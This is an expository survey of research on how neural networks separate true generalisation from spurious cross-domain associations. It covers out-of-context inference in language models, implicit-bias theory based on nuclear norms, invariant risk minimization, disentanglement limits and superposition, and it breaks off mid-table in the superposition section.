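# Separating generalisation from spurious cross-domain association in neural networks

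## What it would mean to separate generalisation from spurious association

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. People then use the program on new inputs, and generalisation is correct behaviour on those inputs. It requires the network to apply what it learned in one context to another, but some of what networks carry over is false in the new context. Researchers would like to stop the false transfers and keep the good ones, but it is not obvious that they can.

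A language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text, can be trained on sentences about invented people. Suppose several of these people live in Paris and speak French, with the two facts given in separate sentences. Another, Raul, appears only in the sentence that he lives in Paris. When asked what Raul speaks, the trained model answers French. If the training is repeated with sentences about coding in Java in place of those about speaking French, the model answers Java when asked what Raul codes in. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, observed both kinds of inference in five language models, the second somewhat more weakly. They attribute both to out-of-context reasoning, in which a model combines facts stored in its weights to infer, at test time, something that no training sentence stated.

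The French answer is generalisation, while the Java answer is misgeneralisation, in which the model applies a learned regularity to a new input and behaves wrongly or in an unwanted way. The link between Paris and Java is a spurious association, meaning that it holds in the training data but not in the situations where the network later uses it. Both links are cross-domain associations because they carry something learned about one subject (where people live) over to another (what they speak, how they program), so a cross-domain association can be right or spurious. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) documents a less clear-cut spurious association, in which language models had learned to tie the grammatical form of a sentence to its subject area and performed worse when a familiar form appeared in another area.

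Nothing in the network marks the Java link as the bad one. If the training sentences describe a company whose Paris office hires only Java programmers, and Raul is its newest employee, the inference that he knows Java is correct. If someone instead applies the model to a hostel full of foreign students in Paris, the inference that they speak French starts to fail. The weights are the same in both cases, and only the part of the world to which someone applies the model differs.

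Other definitions of "spurious" do not always agree with this one. Huang and colleagues, like statisticians, call a correlation spurious when it is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give an example that shows a problem with that definition. The moon governs both the tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, but a model could predict tides from brightness fairly well. The correlation is spurious by the causal definition, even though it would be useful to a forecaster. Bell and Wang found that very few machine-learning papers use the causal definition. Researchers usually object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, because it fails on new data, because a human would not use it, or because it does harm.

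Whether a property is relevant or spurious depends on what the developer wants the network to do. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the running example of a classifier that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so the background predicts the label. The developer regards that link as spurious because a landbird in front of a lake is still a landbird. If the developer wanted to sort the pictures by habitat, the background would be relevant and the shape of the bird would be spurious. Anyone can test a definition based on later use by deploying the network and counting its errors, but applying the definition requires knowing in advance where the network will be used.

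### Weights, activations, features

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed while the network is in use. Activations are the numbers the network computes from an input, layer by layer, so they vary with the input. If a layer has *d* units, its activations for an input *x* form a list of *d* numbers, h(x), which one can picture as a point in *d*-dimensional space.

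A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of cat pictures, whose representations lie far along the directions for furriness and pointy ears and so end up near one another. The representation of an input x is approximately a weighted sum, h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a feature's direction and each α is that feature's strength in x. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that a feature's activation predict the presence of a concept, and that changing the feature change the behaviour that goes with the concept. They treat the idea that features are linear directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions. Researchers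 also use the term loosely, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four different objects that they call features, from single neurons to nodes in a circuit. Feature directions may also overlap, because a network can represent more features than it has dimensions (superposition).

Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on a smaller, more specific dataset, which changes its weights. Ablation sets a component or direction to zero, or to a neutral value, to see what depends on it. Setting a direction φ of length one to zero replaces h with h − (φ·h)φ, which removes the part of h along φ and leaves the part perpendicular to φ unchanged.

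### Three senses of "separate"

Separation by identification concerns whether anyone can tell from the training data which links will hold elsewhere. For the Paris pair, taken alone, nobody can, because replacing "speaks French" with "codes in Java" throughout the first training set produces the second, with the same counts and co-occurrences. An algorithm that had only those counts would have to treat the two links alike. Outside information can distinguish them, and a language model has some from earlier training on ordinary text, where Paris and French often occur together.

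Bell and Wang point out that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training finds. Holding back some of the data for evaluation does not help much. According to *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024), a model that relies on a spurious correlation will score well on any evaluation set that shares the correlation, as usually happens when both sets come from one original dataset. The same guide suggests checking speech recordings by training a predictor on the silent stretches alone. If it can still tell the classes apart, the recording conditions reveal the class. The check relies on a person knowing, from outside the recordings, that silence should hold no information about the speaker's condition. Even if the predictor fails on the silences, the speech itself may still contain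 spurious cues.

Exceptions in the data can sometimes show whether a rule is spurious. A few Paris residents who code in Python would be evidence against the Java rule, although a network may store those people individually and keep the rule.

Separation by representation concerns whether the French inference and the Java inference rely on different components (neurons, directions or layers) of the trained network. If ablating a direction removes one inference but not the other, the two are separate at least to that extent. Two features or behaviours are entangled when they depend on the same components, so that changing one changes the other.

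Separation by intervention concerns whether people can remove the Java inference from a trained network, or prevent it from forming, while keeping the French inference. Any wanted capability lost in a removal is called collateral damage.

Separate storage makes a clean removal more plausible but does not guarantee one. Suppose that, for anyone who lives in Paris, neuron A adds 4 points to the answer Java, neuron B adds another 4, and the best rival answer has 3. Neither neuron plays any part in the French inference, so the two inferences are stored separately. If a researcher finds and ablates only neuron A, the network will still answer Java, by 4 points to 3. Real networks have this kind of redundancy. Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours run through several redundant pathways, and give this as one reason why finding a mechanism does not amount to controlling it.

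*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) used causal tracing to find the layers in which a language model stores a fact, then edited the weights of various layers to change the fact. The success of an edit was essentially unrelated to where the tracing had placed the fact. The experiments covered only simple factual knowledge in two models of at most six billion parameters, and a better localisation method might do better. Still, the result is enough to rule out the assumption that finding where a network stores something shows where to edit it. An editing method can also be less precise than the localisation. For example, ordinary fine-tuning on sentences that correct the Java error can shift any weight in the network, including weights that only the French inference uses.

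An intervention can also succeed without using the data to identify which associations are spurious. A developer who knows that programming languages do not follow from home addresses can remove the Java rule by adding sentences about Paris residents who code in Python, C and Rust. The change removes one bad link that a person had already identified, but does not make the network better at distinguishing good links from bad ones. This matters when interpreting experiments in which the researchers planted the spurious association themselves, because they knew what to remove and a developer with an ordinary dataset often does not.

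### What a fair test of removal measures

Removal is easy if nothing else counts. A network with all its weights at zero will never claim that Raul codes in Java. A fair test therefore has to take four measurements:

- the error itself (does the model still answer Java?)
- a wanted inference of the same kind (does it still answer French?)
- general capability, such as grammar, arithmetic and unrelated facts
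- behaviour on inputs that played no part in designing the removal.

A careless test leaves out the French question. Barez and colleagues propose scoring the specificity of claims about components by dividing an intervention's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. An ablation might lower the rates of Java and French answers by 80 percentage points each and leave arithmetic and grammar unchanged. With only arithmetic and grammar as controls, specificity is 80/(80 + 0 + 0) = 1, a perfect score. Adding the French inference to the controls lowers it to 80/160 = 0.5. The ablation has damaged the model's ability to infer one fact about a person from another, not just the spurious link, and only a control of the same kind could reveal this. Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing any ablation with the ablation of random components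 of the same size, since damaging almost any part of a model will lower some score.

General capability needs to be measured broadly because side effects can appear in unexpected places. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which deleting some people's personal information from a training set increased the model's memorisation of the personal information that remained. Testing only for the deleted information would have made the deletion look successful.

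A model can answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) collected questions that three language models of seven to nine billion parameters had answered correctly in all six attempts. They then changed the surrounding prompt. Some versions included wrong answers to other questions, while the mildest only asked for factual precision. Between 4% and 24% of the answers became wrong. If harmless changes of wording can bring out an error that six attempts did not show, the absence of the Java answer on the developer's own test questions is weak evidence that the link is gone.

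### Memorisation, noise and ignorance

Spurious association is only one of the reasons networks make mistakes, and fixing one may not fix the others. Memorisation is the easiest to confuse with spurious association. In memorisation, the network stores the answer to a single example instead of a rule that covers many. *FairDropout* (2025) cites a common working definition of memorisation as the capacity to predict atypical examples correctly.

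*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) uses a small mathematical model to separate generalisation from spurious association. The task is to tell cows from camels. Each picture has three parts: the animal, the background (grass or sand), and random detail unique to that picture. The animal is the core feature, meaning the property that defines the right answer, and the background is the shortcut, meaning a property that merely accompanies the right answer in the training data. In the simulation, the background agrees with the animal in 90% of training pictures and half of test pictures. The shortcut also has a larger scale, so the trained model learns it faster.

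When Bayat and colleagues leave out the random detail, the model first learns the background, which gets the common pictures right but keeps failing on cows that stand on sand. To fix those failures, the model has to learn the animal. When they put the random detail back, the model fits each cow on sand by its individual specks, so the training error reaches zero and the model no longer has to learn the animal. They prove that, for a linear classifier with enough random detail and a sufficiently fast shortcut, the probability that the predicted label for a new picture matches the background approaches one as the training set grows.

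The spurious association is therefore a rule that the model uses on every picture, while the model memorises each exception separately, which hides the rule's failures during training. Removing the memorised exceptions would leave the rule in place. Experiments on neural networks suggest the same. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that a small set of neurons was critical for the exceptional training examples and had minimal influence on the common ones. Ablating those neurons would make the network fail on the exceptions but leave the shortcut in place. In the cow and camel model, the background and the animal have separate weights, so the background weight can be set to zero, but this would not give the model a rule about animals, which training had little reason to build.

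Random noise is different again, because a fresh sample tends to cancel it. Bell and Wang give the example of a chance correlation between the phase of the moon and air quality, which a new sample corrects. More data will not remove a link that has a lasting cause. If the photographer who signs every picture happens to photograph only waterbirds, a thousand more of those pictures will strengthen the link between signature and label. The link between waterbirds and water would remain even in a perfect sample, because waterbirds do spend more time on water.

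The remaining case is ignorance, where the network lacks the fact. Simhi and colleagues put an instruction to be factual and precise in front of questions that their models had got wrong. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors, depending on the model and the setting, where the models had shown that they had the fact, but only between 0.8% and 3.2% where they had never produced the right answer. An instruction cannot supply a missing fact, so the sensible remedies are to look it up or to decline to answer.

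A model that has learned a spurious rule may answer confidently even when it lacks the relevant fact. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people and varied the probability that a person's surname determined attributes such as birth city. Some standard methods for detecting false answers, which look for signs of uncertainty in the output or the activations, worked well when there was no such link, but most of them failed when the probability was 0.9. Wang and colleagues also trained models to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people, and the models did so less often as the surname link grew stronger. Larger models did no better, though the comparison covered only models with 100 million to one billion parameters. The results fit the explanation that a model lacking a fact normally shows uncertainty because it favours no particular answer,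 whereas a surname link leads it to favour one. Training a network to admit ignorance can therefore work for most unfamiliar people but fail for those whose surnames suggest an answer.

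## Theory: why gradient descent links concepts that occur together

Nearly all neural networks learn by gradient descent. The procedure measures the network's error on the training examples (the loss), calculates how the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Many settings of the weights can fit the examples perfectly, and gradient descent tends to reach some of them rather than others. Researchers call this tendency its implicit bias. Huang and colleagues argue that this bias explains both the French inference and the Java inference, and support the argument with proofs about a single-layer model.

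### A table of names and answers

The task has *n* groups of people. Everyone in a group shares a fact (they live in Paris) and an implication (they speak French, or they code in Java), which differ from group to group. The training data include both the fact and the implication for m_train members of each group, but only the fact for the other m_test members, such as Raul. The model is tested on the missing implications.

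The model is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, cut down to one layer of attention, the operation that combines information from different words of the input. If the attention weights are fixed, the model amounts to a table W with a row for every answer and a column for every name and every relation ("lives in", "speaks"). The score of an answer is the sum of two entries:

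score(answer) = W(answer, name) + W(answer, relation)

The model outputs the answer with the highest score. The column for "speaks" is the same for everybody, so it can raise the scores of languages above those of cities but cannot identify Raul's language. The choice between languages depends on Raul's own column, and no training example about Raul favours one language over another.

Transformers store W as two matrices, the output matrix and the value matrix, whose product is W. Theorists often replace the pair with a single matrix to simplify the analysis. Both versions can represent exactly the same functions if the two factors are wide enough. Huang and colleagues trained both on 20 groups of four people, with the implication given for one person per group. Both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with two matrices got the missing implications right. The single matrix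 had zeros in the entries that link the other three people in each group to implications.

### Two measures of size

Once a model answers every training question correctly, it can still lower its loss by scaling up all its weights, which makes it more confident. The weights therefore keep growing, and only their proportions settle. Huang and colleagues build on earlier theorems, which suggest that these proportions approach those of the smallest weights that give every training answer a margin (its lead over a rival answer) of at least 1. The two versions of the model store different weights, so "smallest" means something different for each.

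The size of the single matrix is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, while the size of the pair is the sum of the squared entries in both matrices. For example, if a single number *w* is stored directly, its squared norm is w². If it is stored as a product a·b, the sum of squares is a² + b², which has a minimum of 2|w| when a and b have equal magnitude. Doubling *w* therefore quadruples the squared norm but only doubles this minimum.

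For a whole table, the singular values take the place of *w*. Any table is a sum of simple patterns, each consisting of multiples of a single row, and the singular values are the strengths of these patterns. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the nuclear norm is their sum. Among all pairs of factors that multiply to give the table, the smallest possible sum of squared entries is twice the nuclear norm. One pattern of strength 2 has the same nuclear norm as two patterns of strength 1, but its squared Frobenius norm is twice as large. Minimising the nuclear norm therefore tends to produce tables built from few patterns (low rank), in which different rows share the same structure.

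A two-by-two example, invented here as an illustration, shows the effect on a missing entry. The rows stand for Alice and Raul, the columns for Paris and French. Three entries are known to be 1, and Raul's entry for French is unknown:

[[1, 1], [1, x]]

The Frobenius norm is √(3 + x²), which is smallest at x = 0. The nuclear norm is the sum of the two singular values. Their squares add up to 3 + x², and their product is |x − 1|, the absolute value of the determinant, so the square of the nuclear norm is 3 + x² + 2|x − 1|. This equals 4 + (1 − x)² for x ≤ 1 and (1 + x)² for x > 1, so the nuclear norm is smallest at x = 1.

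| x | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.29 | 2.50 |

The model has inferred nothing about Raul when x = 0 and has completed the pattern when x = 1, where his row is a copy of Alice's.

### The margin on unseen implications

The theorem about the full task has the same form. For the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, the correct implication of a test person leads every rival answer by at least

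min{√(m_train/m_test), 1}

For the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, its lead over the other implications is exactly zero.

The case of one training person and three test people per group takes only a few lines. The groups are interchangeable, and so are people with the same role within a group, so Huang and colleagues can average a solution over all such exchanges without raising its norm. After averaging, the question is how strongly the table should link test people to their implications. Call this strength *g*, and set the three strengths that training does constrain to their minimum of 1. The part of the nuclear norm that depends on *g* is then proportional to the nuclear norm of

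[[1, √3], [1, √3·g]]

where √3 stands for three identical columns. By the same steps as before, its square is 5 + 3g² + 2√3·|1 − g|. This is smallest at g = 1/√3, or about 0.58, where the norm is 2.73, against 2.91 at g = 0 and 2.83 at g = 1. The sum of squares is 5 + 3g², which is smallest at g = 0. With one training person and one test person, the matrix becomes the illustration above, and *g* is 1.

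A margin of 0.58 is weaker than the margin of 1 guaranteed for training answers, but the weights keep growing. By the time the smallest training margin has reached 10, the inferred answer's margin over each rival is 5.8, or odds of about 320 to 1. The bound depends only on the ratio of the two counts. It is 0.5 with four training people and sixteen test people per group, the proportions Huang and colleagues used for their five language models, and 0.01 with one training person and 10,000 test people. Adding Paris residents whose programming language the text never mentions therefore weakens the guarantee but never reduces it to zero.

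### Neither norm contains anything about cause

Both norms depend only on the numbers in the table, which do not change when French is exchanged for Java. Each version of the model therefore treats the two inferences alike, either making both with a margin of 0.58 or making neither. Storing W as a single matrix would prevent the false inference in this setting, but it would also prevent every true one. Unlike a language model, the model in the theorem has no earlier training that could favour the real pairs.

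The solution is also relevant to whether a model stores the false link separately. Huang and colleagues plot a small case with three groups of four people, three of whom have stated implications. Each name has a vector in a plane, close to the vectors of the others in its group. The vectors for the two relations are perpendicular to the plane and point in opposite directions. Adding the "lives in" vector to Raul's gives a point near Paris, and adding the other relation's vector gives a point near his group's implication, Java. Both answers depend on the same direction in the plane, so ablating it to stop the Java answer would also erase where Raul lives. Turning the vector for Java away from the group would preserve the city but also remove the correct answer for Alice, who codes in Java.

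### How far the proofs reach

The proofs cover a much simpler setting than a working language model. Attention is linear, and in the main theorem it is also fixed. Huang and colleagues analyse trainable attention only for the single matrix, where they show that from a symmetric starting point the model never gives the right implication more than an even share of probability (1 in 20 with 20 groups). For the pair of matrices, the theorem shows that training approaches a point that meets the first-order conditions for the smallest nuclear norm, but such a point need not be the minimum. They conjecture that gradient descent does reach the minimum when there are more than two possible answers. The margin bound also needs a technical assumption about the form of the solution. The theory describes training with very small steps that continues indefinitely, whereas the experiments used AdamW, which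 adapts the step size for each weight.

The data are also idealised, in that everyone in the task who lives in Paris has the same implication. If half of the Paris residents with a stated language coded in Java and half in Python, the symmetry argument would give a solution that favours neither language for Raul. The theorem does not cover a link that holds nine times out of ten, which is closer to most real shortcuts.

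Later work removes some of these restrictions. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, train the attention and value weights of a similar one-layer model and obtain guarantees after a finite number of steps. They prove that the vectors representing two people who share a fact become almost parallel, so anything the last layer then learns about one also applies to the other. Their proof requires the shared facts to appear much more often than the implications, but equal frequencies were enough in their experiments. They measure whether the attribute transfers but do not assess whether the result is true.

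Xu and colleagues also find that the order of training matters. If the model first learns that Alice and Raul both live in Paris, and then that Alice codes in Java, it infers that Raul also codes in Java. If it first learns that Raul lives in Paris and Alice codes in Java, and then that Alice lives in Paris, it fits all three statements but does not make that inference. In this second order, Alice and Raul have nothing in common when their name vectors form, and the second phase of training updates only the last layer. The proof depends on that restriction. A developer could in principle use this order to block a false inference, but it would also block a true one.

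The bias does not produce every valid inference. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) applies the nuclear-norm argument to two-step questions, such as which city Raul works in, given that he works for a certain firm and that the firm is in Paris. In the paper's experiments, models trained only on the single steps failed to combine them, but succeeded once the training data also contained examples that map the firm to itself.

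The two-by-two illustration suggests why. Let the rows be Raul and the firm as inputs, and the columns the firm and Paris as outputs:

[[1, x], [y, 1]]

The trivial examples set y = 1, and the nuclear norm is then smallest at x = 1, which links Raul to Paris. Without them, y is free, and the norm is 2 both at x = y = 0 and at x = y = 1, so minimising it doesn't favour the link. The bias completes patterns whose rows and columns already overlap. The model therefore learns a coincidental link if there is enough overlap, and may fail to learn a valid chain of reasoning if there isn't. Even with the trivial examples, accuracy in Lin and colleagues' experiments fell as the number of relations per person rose from one to nine, both in the one-layer model and in several modern transformer designs.

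There is also some doubt that a norm is the right description of the bias. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) constructs tables with one missing entry. When gradient descent fits two factors to these tables, starting near zero, there is at least an even chance that the missing entry, and with it every norm, goes towards infinity while the rank approaches its minimum. This result concerns matching known entries exactly, whereas Huang and colleagues' concerns ranking the right answer first, so the two do not contradict each other. But it suggests that a preference for few patterns may be the more general tendency, with the nuclear norm as one form of it. Both lead to the same answer in the Paris example, because x = 1 is also the only value that gives the table rank one.

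Such simplifications are common. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) lists synthetic language, reduced architectures and partly frozen weights as the usual assumptions in theories of how transformers learn. It develops its own account, for natural text, from the largest terms of the gradient. The evidence that true and false inferences share a mechanism in full-sized models is still mainly experimental. Xu and colleagues' experiments, on models of up to eight billion parameters, agree qualitatively with their theory.

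### Generalisation and hallucination as tensor completion

Wong (2025), in *'Generalization is hallucination' through the lens of tensor completions*, extends the picture of a partly filled table to whole sentences. Each possible three-word sentence is a cell in a cube, with one axis for each word position. A training corpus fills some cells. For each pair of opening words that occurs in the corpus, the model also learns which third words are unlikely. Training does not constrain its predictions for pairs that never occur, but the model still has to assign probabilities to the words that follow them. Wong calls the filled-in cube a tensor completion (a tensor is a table with any number of axes) and uses the term "artifact" for a new sentence that the model predicts with high confidence.

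Some artifacts are desirable. For example, a model trained on sentences about mice eating cheese may complete a new combination of subject and verb with "cheese". But if names and the word "siblings" replace mice and cheese in the same arrangement, the artifact leads the model to call two people siblings when they may be father and son, or strangers. The cubes for the two examples have the same structure, as do the French and Java training sets. Only further sentences that contradict the false completion can exclude it, and Wong doubts that any corpus contains enough of them.

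In experiments with very small transformers on 400 random datasets, Wong counted a completion as an artifact if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.95. The models produced 5 to 20 times as many artifacts as there were training sentences. A second experiment trained 165 models of different sizes on one set of 29 sentences. Smaller models produced more artifacts, which fits the idea that a shortage of parameters forces a model to reuse patterns. But even the larger models produced more than ten times as many artifacts as there were sentences, so a shortage of parameters cannot be the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues' theorem offers another explanation, since it applies to a model with enough room to store every name separately.

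Wong describes the work as a position paper and offers no proofs. The datasets are random, so there are no outside facts to check the models' extrapolations against. The counts therefore show that confident extrapolation is common in tiny models, but not how much of it would be useful. Wong proposes to reduce hallucination by penalising confident predictions outside the training data, or by adding examples whose correct answer is a special "unsupported" token. Both methods require choosing which unseen sentences to suppress, and a random choice would suppress some good generalisations along with the bad ones. Wong predicts this trade-off but does not measure it.

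### When two rules fit the data equally well

Both accounts rest on what statisticians call the identification problem. Data identify a rule if an unlimited amount of data of the same kind would single it out. If every waterbird in the earlier example stood in front of water and every landbird in front of land, classifying by shape and classifying by background would give the same loss. Gradient descent would still arrive at one of these rules or a mixture of them, possibly the right one, but the selection would come from its implicit bias rather than from the data.

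Machine-learning researchers usually trace the modern form of this argument to two works from 2019, each of which also indicates what extra information could help. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the training data come from several environments, such as different hospitals or cameras, and that each example is labelled with its environment. Its method searches for a representation of the input for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. A link whose strength varies between environments fails this condition.

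The main example in "Invariant Risk Minimization" uses coloured pictures of handwritten digits. The shape of the digit predicts the label 75% of the time in every environment. The colour predicts it 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test. A classifier trained on the pooled data relies more on colour because colour is right more often in training. But the best weight for colour differs between the training environments, because colour gives odds of 9 to 1 for a label in the first and 4 to 1 in the second, while shape gives odds of 3 to 1 in both. Ordinary training reached about 17% accuracy on the test, and invariant risk minimisation reached about 67%. A rule that ignores colour can reach at most 75%.

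If the colour had been right 85% of the time in both environments, nothing would have led the method to reject it. The spurious link has to differ between environments while the real one stays the same, and a developer who doesn't know what the spurious link is can't easily check this. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that, for a linear model, the method can fail unless there are more environments than spurious dimensions. In the nonlinear case, it can fail badly on test data that differ too much from the training data, which is the situation the method was meant for. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared this method and several alternatives with carefully tuned ordinary training on seven image datasets, and none beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average.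 The environments available in practice are therefore often not enough, even though several environments can be enough in principle.

The other work concerns disentangled representations, in which each coordinate follows one factor behind the data, for instance one coordinate for shape and another for background. Many researchers had hoped to learn such representations from unlabelled data alone. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without assumptions about the model and the data. For any set of independent factors, infinitely many other sets mix all of them together but produce the same distribution of observations.

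If two factors z₁ and z₂ are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, the same is true of the mixtures (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. If z₁ is the shape and z₂ the background, each mixture depends on both, and the unlabelled pictures cannot be used to work out which pair is the original. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random starting point and the training settings often mattered more than the choice of method. Without labels, they had no reliable way to recognise the runs that had gone well.

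The theorem does not rule out methods that use additional information, and fairly little can be enough. A follow-up paper, *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020), used pairs of pictures that share some of their factors. It showed that, under suitable assumptions, knowing how many factors changed between the two pictures is enough to identify the factors, even without knowing which ones changed. Interventions can also provide information. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) proved that data in which someone has set individual factors to fixed values can identify the factors up to their order and scale, again under assumptions about how the factors produce the observations. Such data are easy to make in a simulator but hard to get for ordinary text, where nobody can move Raul out of Paris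 and see which of his attributes change.

Even a perfectly disentangled representation does not determine which coordinate a classifier should use. If shape and background predict the same label on every training picture, the last layer can rely on either. Choosing between them requires pictures on which they predict different labels. Last-layer retraining uses such pictures to adjust only the final layer of a trained classifier.

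## Theory: the cost of representing many concepts with shared dimensions

Huang and colleagues' model gives Raul Alice's answer because training gives their names nearly the same vector. A network can transfer what it has learned only if representations overlap to some degree. Suppose the last layer computes the score of the answer "Java" as w·h(x), where h(x) is the representation of the person. A training step on Alice adds η h(Alice) to w, for some number η, so Raul's score changes by η h(Alice)·h(Raul). If the two representations are perpendicular, his score does not change. If they are identical, his score changes exactly as much as hers, but then this layer can never give them different answers.

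### Judging similarity and telling items apart

Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, calculate how much accuracy at telling items apart a model must give up to judge similarity well. They compare two tasks that each present two items and then a probe. In the similarity task, the probe is a new item, and the model has to pick the item closer to it (for example, which of two birth years is nearer to 1620). In the identification task, the probe is a copy of one of the two items, and the model has to pick that one. The model picks each item with a probability proportional to the item's similarity to the probe.

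With perfect precision, the two tasks would not conflict. If similarity fell steeply with distance, two items could have similarities to the probe of 0.000001 and 0.000000001, and the model would still pick the nearer one 1,000 times out of 1,001. In practice, noise, rounding or the network's own operations erase such small differences. Nurisso and colleagues represent this as a finite resolution, where the model treats all items beyond a certain distance as equally dissimilar. In the simplest version, similarity is 1 within that distance and 0 beyond it, and the model guesses when both items have the same similarity.

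Let b be the share of the space that counts as similar to a given probe. In a homogeneous space, b is the same for every probe, and the accuracies follow from counting cases. In the similarity task, exactly one of two random items counts as similar with probability 2b(1 − b), and the model then answers correctly. Otherwise it guesses and is right half the time. In the identification task, the matching item always counts as similar, so the model guesses only if the other item does too, which has probability b. The accuracies are therefore

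p_S = 2b(1 − b) + ½[1 − 2b(1 − b)] = ½ + b − b²

p_I = (1 − b) + ½b = 1 − ½b

Nurisso and colleagues also derive formulas for *n* items. The identification formula is (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ)/(nb), which is close to 1/(nb) when *n* is large. The table gives values for two and ten items, where guessing would score 0.50 and 0.10.

| b | Similarity, 2 items | Identification, 2 items | Similarity, 10 items | Identification, 10 items |
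|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

With two items, widening b from 0.1 to 0.5 improves similarity judgements but makes identification worse. Beyond 0.5 both scores fall, because both items increasingly count as similar to the probe. With ten items, the narrowest of the three settings is best at both tasks, so a representation suited to comparing two items works badly for ten at once. Noise lowers all the scores, and similarity judgements also get worse if some regions of the space are more crowded than others.

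The cleanest test used a small network with a ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Nurisso and colleagues trained it on the similarity task with 50 points on a circle, each represented by ten numbers. Identification and similarity judgements both improved at first. Then identification kept improving while similarity judgements got worse, close to the curve that the theory predicts for a similarity that declines linearly. The network's finite resolution arose during training rather than being built in. Training gave distant points vectors with a negative product, which the ReLU turned into zero. When the same network learned only to reproduce its input, identification improved but similarity judgements did not.

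The evidence from larger networks is more mixed. Nurisso and colleagues fine-tuned a convolutional network (a standard design for images) on photographs of 200 bird species. One part of the loss trained it to recognise the species, and another trained it to judge which species are close evolutionary relatives. At one similarity threshold, more weight on relatedness improved the relatedness judgements but worsened recognition. At a slightly higher threshold, both improved. Two vision-language models, which take images and text together, had to match a coloured square to one of 4 to 12 others. Their accuracy at finding the identical colour fell as the number of squares grew, along a curve that the formula could fit.

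Three language models read up to 100 statements of the form "A was born in 1204" and had to name the person born in a given year. Their accuracy fell much more slowly than the predicted 1/n. This may be because the prompt contains the year itself, so a model can match the digits instead of comparing meanings. The theory also assumes that representations are not built from reusable parts, but a written year is built from reusable digits.

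### Confusing two items is different from believing a false link

In the identification task, the right answer is one of the options and the model picks another. In the Java example, the model instead extends a rule to Raul, and the training data contain no fact about his programming language that it could confuse with Alice's. The theory also takes the distances between items as given and counts an answer as right when it agrees with them, but the Java error comes from using the wrong distance. Two people in the same city are close in a way that matters for the language they speak but not for the language they code in. Narrowing b would make the model less likely to extend either language from Alice to Raul, and widening it would make both extensions more likely, so changing b cannot separate them.

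The result is relevant to errors about facts in the training data. If a network has learned that Alice codes in Java and Raul in Python, but its representations of them are close, it may answer "Java" when asked about Raul. Such mix-ups should become more common as the number of similar people the network must distinguish at once grows. A developer could count them as false associations, but a more distinct representation of Raul would fix this one, and that would not prevent errors about a person whose programming language never appeared in the training data.

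### Superposition

Unrelated concepts can also interfere if a network represents more of them than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies this with a network trained to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. The network computes h = Wx, where each column of W is the direction of one feature, and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + bias). Without the ReLU, the network does best by keeping as many features as it has dimensions and dropping the rest. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on sparsity, meaning how rarely each feature is active. With 20 features and five dimensions, the network kept the five most important features when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them in overlapping directions, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

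Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. In this illustration the features are equally important and are either 0 or 1, the bias is zero, and their directions are 120 degrees apart:

φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (−½, ½√3), φ₃ = (−½, −½√3)

Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −½ with each of the others. The network recovers a feature by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction.

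| Active features | Products with h | After the ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| first only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| first and second | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | ½ |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

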